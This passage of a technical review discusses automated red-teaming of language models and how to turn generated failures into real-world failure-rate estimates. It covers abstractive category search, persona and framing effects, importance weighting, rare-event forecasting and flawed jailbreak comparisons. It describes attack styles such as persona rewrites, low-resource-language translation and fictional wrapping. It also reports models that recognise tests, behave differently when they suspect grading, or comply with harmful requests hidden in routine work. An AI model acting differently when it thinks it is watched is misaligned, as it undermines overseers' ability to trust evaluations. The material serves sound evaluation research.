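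Diversity rewards can also destabilise training. In one set-up, Padmakumar and colleagues found that adding a diversity term slightly lowered the success rate on behaviours in the training set and raised it on new ones. When they added the term to their previously best configuration, training broke down for reasons they could not explain, and the success rate became extremely low.

A tester can check whether two failures are of the same kind by changing the same feature in both questions and asking them again. If the tester changes 2024 to 2023 in 300 differently worded questions, updates the reference answers to match, and the tested model now answers them all correctly, the generator has probably found the same failure 300 times.

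## Searching for failures that ordinary users would meet

A generator can find a question that the target reliably gets wrong but that no user will ever ask. Suppose a question is 30 tokens long, and a user would choose each token, given the ones before it, with probability 0.3. The question reads naturally, but the chance that a given user writes exactly those words is $0.3^{30}$, or about 2 in $10^{16}$. A service that answers a billion questions a day would receive it about once in 13,000 years. The failure matters to users only if many other questions cause it too. If the target answers correctly when "What are" becomes "List", the tester has learned only how the target handles one particular wording.

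### Fluent questions and likely questions

A question is fluent if it reads like ordinary text, and likely if users often send it or something close to it. For example, "wat day is easter this yr" is likely but not fluent. A well-written paragraph about the customs duty on ninth-century fishing boats is fluent, but users will probably never send it.

A KL penalty is much better at keeping questions fluent than at keeping them likely to come from users. Suppose one in a million of the starting generator's questions concerns some obscure topic. A generator that now writes only about that topic, but words its questions as before, has a penalty of $\log 10^6$, or about 14 (before multiplying by $\beta$). A generator that always writes the same 30 random tokens, each of which had a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the starting model, has a penalty of $30 \log 10^4$, or about 276, which is twenty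 times as large. The starting model is also a poor stand-in for users, since its questions reflect its own training and the tester's prompt.

Researchers who ask for "natural" prompts often have another purpose in mind. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) requires low perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds unsurprising, because simple filters can block anything else. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, do separate fluent prompts from likely ones. Their generator continued an ordinary Reddit conversation, and the aim was to make the target add something unsafe. The reward was

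$$R = \alpha\,u(y) + \zeta\,u(x,y) + \gamma\,\frac{\log p(x \mid s)}{|x|},$$

where $s$ is the conversation so far, $x$ is the generator's text, $y$ is the target's reply and $u$ is a safety classifier's score. The last term is the average log-probability per token that the target itself gives to the generator's text. When Hardy and colleagues trained for unsafe replies alone, perplexity rose, and the weight $\gamma$ let them trade success against likelihood.

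This is an improvement, but the term measures what the target would write next, which may differ from what a user would write. Dividing by the length $|x|$ also means that a long text is not penalized for being very specific. The result is still closer to a measure of fluency than to a measure of how often people ask the question.

### Categories instead of questions

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) changed the search target to *categories* of questions. Their generator describes each category in plain language, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." A separate model, which the search never changes, then writes questions that fit the description. If many of these questions draw bad replies, the failure doesn't depend on exact wording.

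They looked for breaches of character, where a model breaks a rule about how an assistant should behave. They took 12 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, including "The assistant should not be sexist" and a rule against claiming a personal history.

To learn how people write, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million user questions from public datasets. WildChat, a set of logged ChatGPT conversations, supplied 51.3%, and another set of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat, supplied 33.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each question in ten sentences, called attributes, covering features such as topic, tone and format. The team split the ten attributes into four categories, with one, two, three and four attributes. They then fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models. The *category generator* learned to write categories in roughly the proportions found in the data, and the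 *query generator* learned to write a question for a given category.

The judge was a *reward model*, one for each principle, that gives a question and reply a higher number the worse the breach. Training it required only the text of the principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote categories likely to provoke a breach, the query generator turned these and some random categories into questions, and Claude answered each question several times, from well to badly. GPT-4.1-Mini then looked at pairs of these exchanges and picked the worse one. The reward model learned scores $r$ that fit

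$$\Pr(A \text{ is worse than } B) = S(r_A - r_B),$$

where $S$ is the logistic function. A gap of 2 points means an 88% chance that GPT-4.1-Mini would call $A$ worse. The zero point has no special meaning, and scores for different principles are not comparable.

Many breaches happen because the user asked for one. A *filter model*, trained in the same way on pairs of questions, scores how innocent a question is. When the filter is on, any exchange whose question scores below a threshold gets a fixed minimum reward, however bad the reply. Raising the threshold limits the search to more innocent questions.

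### Two ways to search

Category-level reinforcement learning, or CRL, trains the category generator. At each step, the generator writes 16 categories in eight pairs. The query generator writes several questions for each category, the target answers them, and the reward model scores the replies. A category's reward is the highest of these scores. Its advantage is its reward minus that of the other category in the pair, so rewards of 6 and 2 give advantages of 4 and −4. Rahn and colleagues judged the final categories by their mean score, but found that training on the maximum produced higher means.

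CRL has no KL penalty because the starting category generator produces extremely varied text, and keeping the trained generator close to it made training unstable. The questions stay readable because the query generator is unchanged.

The other algorithm, query-category iteration (QCI), changes no weights. It begins with 240 random categories, asks the target one question from each, and keeps the five exchanges with the highest scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads those five and writes five attributes that the questions share, which together form the new category. QCI then asks 40 questions from categories with only one of the five attributes, 40 from categories with two, and so on up to all five, plus 40 from new random categories. The five highest-scoring exchanges so far go back to Claude, and the cycle repeats.

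The partial categories help identify which attributes matter. If questions about prison survival tools score well whether or not they ask for a numbered list, the next description will tend to omit that requirement. Each search settles quickly near its starting point, so a run consists of 15 parallel searches, and the result is the best category from any of them.

### What the searches found

In the main comparison, Rahn and colleagues gave each method 102,400 questions to put to the target model per run, with three runs per setting. The baseline drew random categories from the untrained category generator and kept the best. They compare this baseline to simulating a deployment. They tested seven target models, but the three Claude models appear only in the examples. The scores below are the mean reward in the best category.

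| Target | Principle | Random | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AI supremacy | 2.9 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Illegal activity | −2.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Religious discrimination | −0.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | AI supremacy | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | Illegal activity | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | Religious discrimination | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

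Both algorithms beat random sampling in every setting, including all 12 principles on Llama. QCI found good categories with fewer questions, but CRL's final results were usually slightly better.

But these runs didn't use the filter, so they provide little evidence about innocent users. For the principle against abusing the user, CRL's best category on GPT-4.1-Mini scored 9.1, compared with −1.5 for random sampling. That category had more than ten attributes, including strong profanity in Spanish and an instruction to be rude, and anyone who writes such a message wants to be insulted. The harmless examples came from searches with the filter on, and the paper doesn't compare those searches with random sampling.

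One of the harmless categories is short, direct requests in Chinese for a colloquial essay of a stated length about the Spring Festival. Claude Sonnet 4 often broke the rule against claiming a personal history by replying with fond memories, such as its mother shopping for the New Year half a month ahead. When Rahn and colleagues removed these attributes of the request one at a time, the rate of such replies fell at each step, though brevity mattered least.

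People surely send requests like this, but it is less clear that the reply is a failure. Someone who asks for a chatty essay about a family holiday may well want a first-person narrator, and is unlikely to believe that the model is describing its own family.

### How realistic the categories are

A category of questions can be plausible but rare. In another of the examples, the user asks in Russian for a specified number of drawbacks of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. GPT-4.1-Mini judged that Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in 29% of its replies. Rahn and colleagues then changed one attribute at a time, such as replacing Paris with Rome or Russian with Spanish, and every change lowered the rate. They take this as a sign that the search had found a local optimum, but it also means that the failure is concentrated in a narrow set of questions.

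If each of those four attributes fitted one question in a hundred, independently of the others, the category would contain one question in a hundred million. A service that receives a billion questions a day would get ten of them and give about three bad replies. The attributes surely aren't independent, so the true share could be much larger. The search doesn't measure that share, so estimating how often a failure occurs in use takes separate work. The reward depends only on how badly the target behaves inside the category, and adding attributes usually increases the reward.

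The query generator may also write unrealistic questions for long categories. It learned from descriptions with at most four attributes, but CRL's best categories sometimes had ten or more. Its training didn't show it how real users would write a question that meets ten conditions at once, perhaps because almost none do. QCI is the safer choice here, even where CRL scores higher, because it limits categories to five attributes.

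The public data may also differ from a given product's traffic, since people ask a general chatbot different things than they ask a bank's chatbot or a coding agent. The team used only the first message of each conversation, so the method cannot find failures that build up over several turns. A developer with its own logs could improve the method considerably by retraining both generators on them.

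Finally, a reward model picks the best category, and it was trained to detect breaches using replies that Claude was instructed to write. The top category out of thousands may score highly partly because of the reward model's errors, so a tester should recheck it on new questions.

A related search in *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that such failures survive rewording. The search weighted each attribute by the total score of the best questions that contained it, then wrote new questions from up to five attributes drawn by weight. It found ordinary prompts on which much stronger models failed. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues suspect that the models learned from separate batches of training data to respond to the form of a question, in this case by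 contradicting the user.

Researchers rewrote each of the 45 best prompts from a search in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. Failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent, only slightly below those of the original prompts, so the failures don't depend on exact wording. This doesn't show that users are likely to ask these questions, because the attributes came from a training dataset rather than from user logs.

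### Personas and instructions

A simpler way to imitate users is to tell the generator to write as one. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o rewrite known harmful requests in the character of either a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user. GPT-4o was also the target and the judge. The baseline, an existing method called RainbowPlus, rewrote the same requests by risk category and style of attack. Each condition produced about 2,000 prompts. The diversity score is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

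| Persona added to the baseline | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist (expert) | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 13% | 0.54 |
| Experts generated to suit each prompt | 23% | 0.62 |
| Users generated to suit each prompt | 15% | 0.67 |

Expert personas made the target model fail more often, so a tester who compares personas by success rate would discard the ordinary-user personas. But the ordinary-user personas changed the kinds of prompts that succeeded. Successful prompts in the voice of the stay-at-home mother included words like "homemade" and "secretly".

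Personas do not make the prompts realistic. The instructions asked for a harmful prompt for every persona, and one result began "How can I, as a concerned stay-at-home mom", which is a language model's imitation of such a person, not what she would type. Deng and colleagues warn that the personas can be stereotypical, and say they did not design the method to reproduce what real people would try. Personas add variety, but a model trained on real questions is a better guide to what users write.

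Instructions affect the search even when they don't include a persona. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from one line to over five hundred words. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. They had the same attacking model write 100 attacks from each version and sent every attack to five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

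Instructions that included examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that did not, at 15.1% against 18.7%. These figures come from only five original texts, so some other difference between the texts could be responsible. The evidence on detail is stronger because Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied how specific the instructions were. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate for physical harms fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harms, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%.

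The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of target model. A typical difference between kinds of harm changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, and a typical difference between targets by 1.31. These estimates are rough because there were only three kinds of harm and five targets, but they are a good reason to publish the instructions along with the results. In abstractive red-teaming, the text of each principle steers the search in the same way. For example, a principle that allowed fictional narrators would have removed the Spring Festival essays from the results.

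### When the target recognises a test

A realistic question can still give misleading results if the target can tell that it comes from a tester. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may then behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it expects its actions in a simulation to have no consequences. The wording alone can reveal that a conversation is a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models often classified a conversation as a test even when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, stated that they were talking to real users.

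Recent models more often say they suspect they are being tested. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more of these remarks than with earlier models, and internal activity that largely distinguishes tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also voiced the suspicion much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Transformer. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that a model is not shown to be reliable just because no failures were observed.

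It is unclear how much this changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Such remarks are also an incomplete measure, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A more demanding check is to show the target two transcripts, one real and one from a test, and ask which is more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) applied this check to Petri, a tool in which an auditing model invents a scenario and plays everyone the target interacts with. The real transcripts came from WildChat. A target that could not tell the two apart would choose the test transcript half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of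 the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%.

To improve the tests, Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft four versions of each move. A copy of the target criticised each draft, the auditor revised it twice, and the copy chose the version that looked most like real use. The rates rose to 26%, 7% and 6%, but the tests were still easy to spot. They also drifted from their assigned purpose, most of all with GPT-5.5, which considered that purpose in its criticisms only 9% of the time.

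The more realistic tests uncovered different failures. In the original tests, a harmful request was usually obvious and Sonnet 4.6 refused it. When the same kind of harm was part of routine work, the model often complied, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, because the new scenarios no longer provoked drastic steps such as emailing a regulator.

A query generator trained on WildChat should have an advantage over an auditor that simulates a whole workplace, because it only has to fake single questions. Testers can check this by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the artificial setting, which is the problem,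 from suspicion caused by the task itself. A trick question about leap days might make a model suspicious, but it would do the same coming from a real user, so the test is still representative.

Searching for failures can make a test less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues also used the extra computing to run longer audits with many branches, and kept the branch with the worst behaviour. Those branches showed more misbehaviour than the carefully revised tests, but the target models judged them far less realistic. A generator rewarded for causing errors repeats this kind of selection thousands of times, so testers should measure realism on the failures as well as on the full set of questions.

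## What a failure rate on generated questions measures

Suppose 99.9% of the questions a target model receives in real use are of a common kind, and the model fails 0.1% of those. The other 0.1% combine leap days with time zones, and the model fails half of them. A generator trained to make the model fail has learned to write the rare kind 90% of the time.

| | Common questions | Rare questions | Overall failure rate |
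|---|---|---|---|
| Target's failure rate | 0.1% | 50% | |
| Share of questions in real use | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Share of generated questions | 10% | 90% | 45% |

The failure rate on generated questions is 300 times the rate on real ones, although the target answers each kind of question equally well in both cases. A less successful generator, with 10% of its questions in the rare group, would produce a failure rate of about 5% for the same target, so the rate depends on both the generator and the target.

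The failure rate on generated questions is also a poor guide to progress. If the developer fixed every failure in the rare group, that rate would fall from 45% to 0.01%, but the failure rate in real use would fall only from 0.15% to 0.10%, because two thirds of real failures come from common questions, which the generator seldom writes.

### Importance weighting

If the tester knows how often each question occurs in real use and how often the generator writes it, a simple correction recovers the real rate. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of question $x$ in real use, $G(x)$ the probability that the generator writes it, and $e(x)$ the probability that the target fails it. The real failure rate is

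$$R = \sum_x P(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x G(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{G(x)}\,e(x).$$

The second sum is an average over the generator's questions, in which each failure counts $P(x)/G(x)$ times instead of once. This ratio is the *importance weight*. In the example, it is $0.999/0.1 = 9.99$ for a common question and $0.001/0.9 = 0.0011$ for a rare one. The weighted average is

$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times 9.99 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.0011 = 0.0015,$$

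which is the 0.15% we started with.

This holds on average over many repetitions, but a tester usually has one set of questions. In a typical set of 1,000, 900 are rare and 450 of those produce failures, which add 0.05 percentage points to the estimate. The other 100 are common. The chance that the target answers all of them correctly is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, and the estimate is then 0.05%, a third of the true rate. If the target fails just one, that failure adds a percentage point and raises the estimate to about 1%, seven times the true rate.

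The usual error bars are calculated from the sample, so they don't reflect failures it missed. A tester who sees no common failures would calculate a 95% margin of about 0.003 percentage points around the estimate of 0.05%. On average, this generator needs nearly seven times as many questions as plain random sampling to reach the same precision. If it has collapsed completely and never writes a common question, weighting can't correct the estimate, because the sample contains no common questions to weight.

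With real text, the weight for each question is uncertain. A tester who has the generator's parameters can calculate the probability of any question it writes, but nobody knows the probability that a user will write the same words. A language model trained on user logs can estimate it, but its errors multiply across tokens. If the estimate is off by a factor of 2 on each of 30 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of about a billion. Weighting whole categories of questions is easier, but it assumes that generated questions in a category are as hard as the ones users ask.

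The method works better for the narrower problem of estimating how often a model gives a bad reply to one fixed question. A second model proposes replies, and both models give an exact probability for every token, so the weights are known. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones for most questions. The second model can still miss part of the distribution. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the second model seldom proposes some of the more likely bad replies, the weights can become extreme and the estimate unreliable, even though the sample contains many more failures than an ordinary one.

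### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, worked out how the two tasks differ. To find a failure as quickly as possible, a tester who knew $e(x)$ would try the single worst input again and again. To estimate the failure rate as precisely as possible, the same tester would draw inputs with probability

$$G^*(x) \propto P(x)\,\sqrt{e(x)}.$$

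In the two-group example, the best generator for finding failures would write only rare questions, while the best one for estimating the failure rate would write rare questions about 2% of the time. Even the second generator would need only about 30% fewer questions than random sampling, because most failures are on common questions, which the model rarely gets wrong.

Uesato and colleagues tested both tasks on two agents trained by reinforcement learning. One drove a simulated car, and the other kept a simulated human body standing. The second agent fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, which was too rare to learn much from, so the researchers trained a predictor of failure on earlier versions of the agent that had failed more often. The table gives the number of attempts each method needed. For the failure rate, a method had to estimate the true value to within a factor of three 95%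 of the time.

| Task | Method | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median) | Random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| | With predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| | With predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor made finding a failure hundreds or thousands of times more efficient, but estimating the failure rate only 14 and 34 times more efficient. Estimation gained less because it requires sampling every kind of failure that matters, whereas a search can stop after finding one failure of any kind.

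Their method of drawing inputs doesn't require knowing $P(x)$, only a supply of ordinary cases. They drew ordinary starting conditions at random, predicted the chance of failure $\hat e(x)$ for each one, and kept that condition for testing with probability $\sqrt{\hat e(x)}$. They then computed the failure rate among the tested conditions, counting each failure $1/\sqrt{\hat e(x)}$ times, and multiplied it by the average of $\sqrt{\hat e(x)}$ over ordinary conditions to get the failure rate in ordinary use. A tester with a log of real questions can do the same, and the failures that a generator has found are good training data for the predictor.

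If the predictor wrongly gives a very low chance of failure to questions the target often fails, the tester will seldom keep those questions and will usually underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside and relying on it if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Active testing

When real questions are plentiful but checking the answers is expensive, the tester has to choose which ones to check. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, studied this choice. Checking only the questions on which a model is least certain will probably overestimate its average loss, since those questions tend to be harder than average. They corrected for this by making the choice random, with known probabilities, and weighting the results. For a pool of $N$ questions, of which the tester checks $M$ without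 repeats, the loss on the $m$-th question gets the weight

$$w_m = 1 - \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{r_m}\right),$$

where $r_m$ is the chance that the tester would choose that question, divided by the average chance for the questions left at that point. If every remaining question is equally likely, the weight is 1. Suppose the pool has 1,000 questions and the tester will check 100. A first question that was five times as likely to be chosen as an average one gets a weight of 0.28, and one that was a fifth as likely gets 4.6.

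The average weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the whole pool, provided every question has some chance of selection. Better predictions of the loss reduce the estimate's variance. If the predictions were perfect, choosing questions in proportion to their true loss would give the exact pool loss from a single question. Kossen and colleagues used a separate model, often a group of models similar to the one under test, to predict where the tested model would go wrong. The tested model's own uncertainty is a weaker guide because it provides no second prediction to compare with the model's answer.

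*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same estimator to language models. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) reduces the variance further by using easily obtained predictions of the answers, and provides confidence intervals valid for large samples. Both start from a pool of existing questions, so their estimates reflect real use only if the pool does.

Kim, Gu and colleagues needed no pool because they defined the distribution themselves. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), they took school mathematics problems and turned the names and numbers into slots, giving about 100,000 versions of each problem. Each version was equally likely by definition, so $P(x)$ was known exactly. They learned which slot values were associated with failures, sampled those values more often, and weighted the results to correct for the extra sampling.

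The failures were concentrated. One problem is to find how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, and 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In one version, the model had to calculate 2/7 of 84 and answered 12 instead of 24.

In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer questions than random sampling to reach the same precision, but most reductions were less than tenfold. The savings were largest when failures were rare and concentrated, and Kim and colleagues warn that the method may do little better than random sampling when errors are spread out. The estimates also revealed differences between models that looked equally good. On one problem, all three tested models were more than 99.9% accurate, but their failure rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%. These rates are for the majority answer from 16 attempts,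 so a user who asks once will see more errors.

To limit the weights, Kim and colleagues mixed between 10% and 50% ordinary questions into the sample. If ordinary questions make up a share $\lambda$ of the sample, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. In the two-group example, a half-and-half mixture lowers the weight of a common failure from 9.99 to 1.8. The tester would then need about 20% more questions than with random sampling, instead of nearly seven times as many, and would still find hundreds of rare failures.

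### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in any affordable test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a question can have a small chance of drawing a bad reply even when every reply the tester has seen was good. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability, $p$. For each test question, they calculate

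$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Under fairly general conditions, extreme-value theory (the mathematics of maxima) implies that the highest values of $\psi$ grow roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

Suppose one test question in 100 has a $p$ of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least 0.01. Then a tenfold increase in the number of questions lowers $-\log p$ by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If each of the next two tenfold increases also lowers it by a third, the worst of 100,000 questions will have a $p$ of about 0.13, so it will draw a bad reply about one time in eight.

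Jones and colleagues tested this with questions a model had written to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the method's forecast for the worst single question was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In most of these experiments, $p$ was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation to calculate than the probability of any harmful reply. A smaller experiment that sampled whole replies also gave accurate forecasts.

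The method assumes that the test questions and the questions the model later receives come from the same distribution. Questions from a generator trained to cause failures break this assumption, so a tester should fit the line to questions from logs or a small trial release. Jones and colleagues note that optimised searches can also find behaviours too rare ever to occur in use, and miss others because they search in the wrong place.

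*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses another method to estimate how often a model fails after further training has made it safer. It partly reverses the training's effect on the model's outputs so that failures become common enough to count, then works back to the safer model's failure rate. According to the paper, a test of 2,000 runs will typically find no failures in such models, so it cannot show whether the training made failures rarer.

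### What finding nothing proves

A test of 2,000 random questions without a failure does provide an upper limit. If the real failure rate is $R$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent questions is $(1-R)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $R$ gives

$$R = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) traces to a 1983 discussion of medical risks by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If 2,000 questions produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.15%. The target in the two-group example fails at that rate, and it would get through 2,000 questions without a failure about one time in twenty.

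The limit is weaker if the questions resemble one another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey statistics, in which the effective number of questions is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions in each cluster of similar questions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If the 2,000 questions are 80 templates with 25 versions each, and $\rho$ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 590 independent questions, and the limit rises to about 0.5%. Kaur calls this use of the correction a rough guide, since the correction was designed for variances.

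A generator that searches for failures and finds none gives no such limit. Its questions are not a random sample of real ones, so the target could still fail most real questions of a kind the generator never wrote. Kaur counts a whole search as one trial, even if it produces a thousand questions. The questions are not independent, because each may depend on the results of earlier ones.

To learn something from a failed search, the tester has to know how often it succeeds when there is something to find. This requires a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault. Let $q_1$ be the share of searches that report the fault in models that have it, and $q_0$ the share that report it in models that don't. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the target has the fault by

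$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, this ratio is one ninth. A tester who initially gave the fault a 50% probability should now lower that to 10%. If the search instead reports the fault in 85% of sound models, perhaps because the judge is poor, the same result lowers the probability only to 40%. A high success rate therefore isn't enough to make a search informative.

A control also has to resemble the target. A deliberately planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, and a target that detects a test may suppress a fault that the control shows. In either case, the failed search would look more reassuring than it is.

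### Comparing models on questions that fooled one of them

Two models that are equally reliable for users can have very different failure rates on generated questions. Suppose models A and B each fail 2% of real questions. Date questions make up 5% of real use, and unit conversions make up another 5%. Model A fails 40% of the date questions and nothing else, while model B fails 40% of the unit conversions and nothing else. If a generator trained against A writes 90% date questions and 10% unit conversions, A fails 36% of its questions and B fails 4%. A generator trained against B could reverse the result.

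Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with filtered questions. They used four datasets and 18 language models, from versions of BERT to versions of DeBERTa. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, consist of multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

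Each of the 18 models served in turn as the adversary, the model used to decide which questions were easy. The AFLite method trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of random samples of the training data. It removed a test question if enough of these classifiers answered it correctly, then repeated the process on what was left. The first round usually removed more than half of the questions. Phang and colleagues had separately trained all 18 models on the full training data, and they then tested each one on every filtered set.

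The filtered questions were harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would give about 33%. Stronger adversaries generally produced sets that were harder for all the models, though a few of the weakest models did slightly better on some of these sets.

However, the ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Part of this is probably noise. With the strongest adversaries, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places. On the two common-sense datasets, where scores stayed further apart, the stronger models still tended to score higher, but their exact order depended on the adversary.

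A tested model with the same pretrained base as the adversary usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose, which noise doesn't explain. The two had been trained separately for the task, so sharing a base was enough to put the tested model at a disadvantage. A generator trained against one version of a commercial model may therefore be unfair to later versions too.

The filtering also favoured questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test question, and at least three had to agree for the question to be included. Stronger adversaries left questions with lower agreement. Some of these questions may be difficult, some ambiguous and some mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. Whatever the reason, the comparison between models came to depend on the questions with the least certain answers.

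They found similar signs in two datasets where people had written questions to fool a particular model. On two of the three rounds of ANLI, a harder dataset similar to MNLI, the model that the writers had tried to fool scored well below chance, while most others scored near chance. This evidence is thinner, since only two of the models they tested had been targets for such datasets. All of the models are also old, and filtering questions differs from generating them. But a trained generator can specialise in one model's weaknesses more freely than a filter can, so there is little reason to expect it to be fairer.

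Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and advise against using the adversary to measure how hard a dataset is. To compare A and B, a tester can also train a generator against each with the same budget, then test both models on both sets of questions. In the example, each model would then fail 20% of the combined set. To learn which model fails less often in real use, the tester still needs a weighted or random sample of real questions.

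### Comparing success rates between studies

Comparing published rates is even harder, because the studies often measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, the red-teaming term for failure rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and the test must measure them accurately.

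Their main example of the first problem is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an earlier attack. For its own attack, the study sampled 392 replies to each harmful request and counted a success if the judge accepted the most harmful-looking one. For the earlier attack, it sampled one reply per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so much of the gap could come from the number of attempts.

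Chouldechova and colleagues then took another set of harmful requests and sent each one, unchanged, to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with the sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 purpose-built attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although that study used a different judge.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. They compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 replies and the story attack could use only one. When both could use five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from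 five to one in the second comparison, so the limit on replies may not account for the whole reversal.

The average success rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate for many attempts, because the result also depends on how the chances of success vary between requests. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, then 90 attempts at each give a success rate of $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%. But the average would also be 1% if one request in a hundred always succeeded and the rest never did, and then 90 attempts would still give 1%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a distribution to these chances from a few attempts at each request and uses it to predict the success rate for many.

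The judge can change a comparison just as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96% of the time according to a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% according to a language model with detailed criteria. That ranked it first of the eight attacks with the first judge and last with the second. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one target and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

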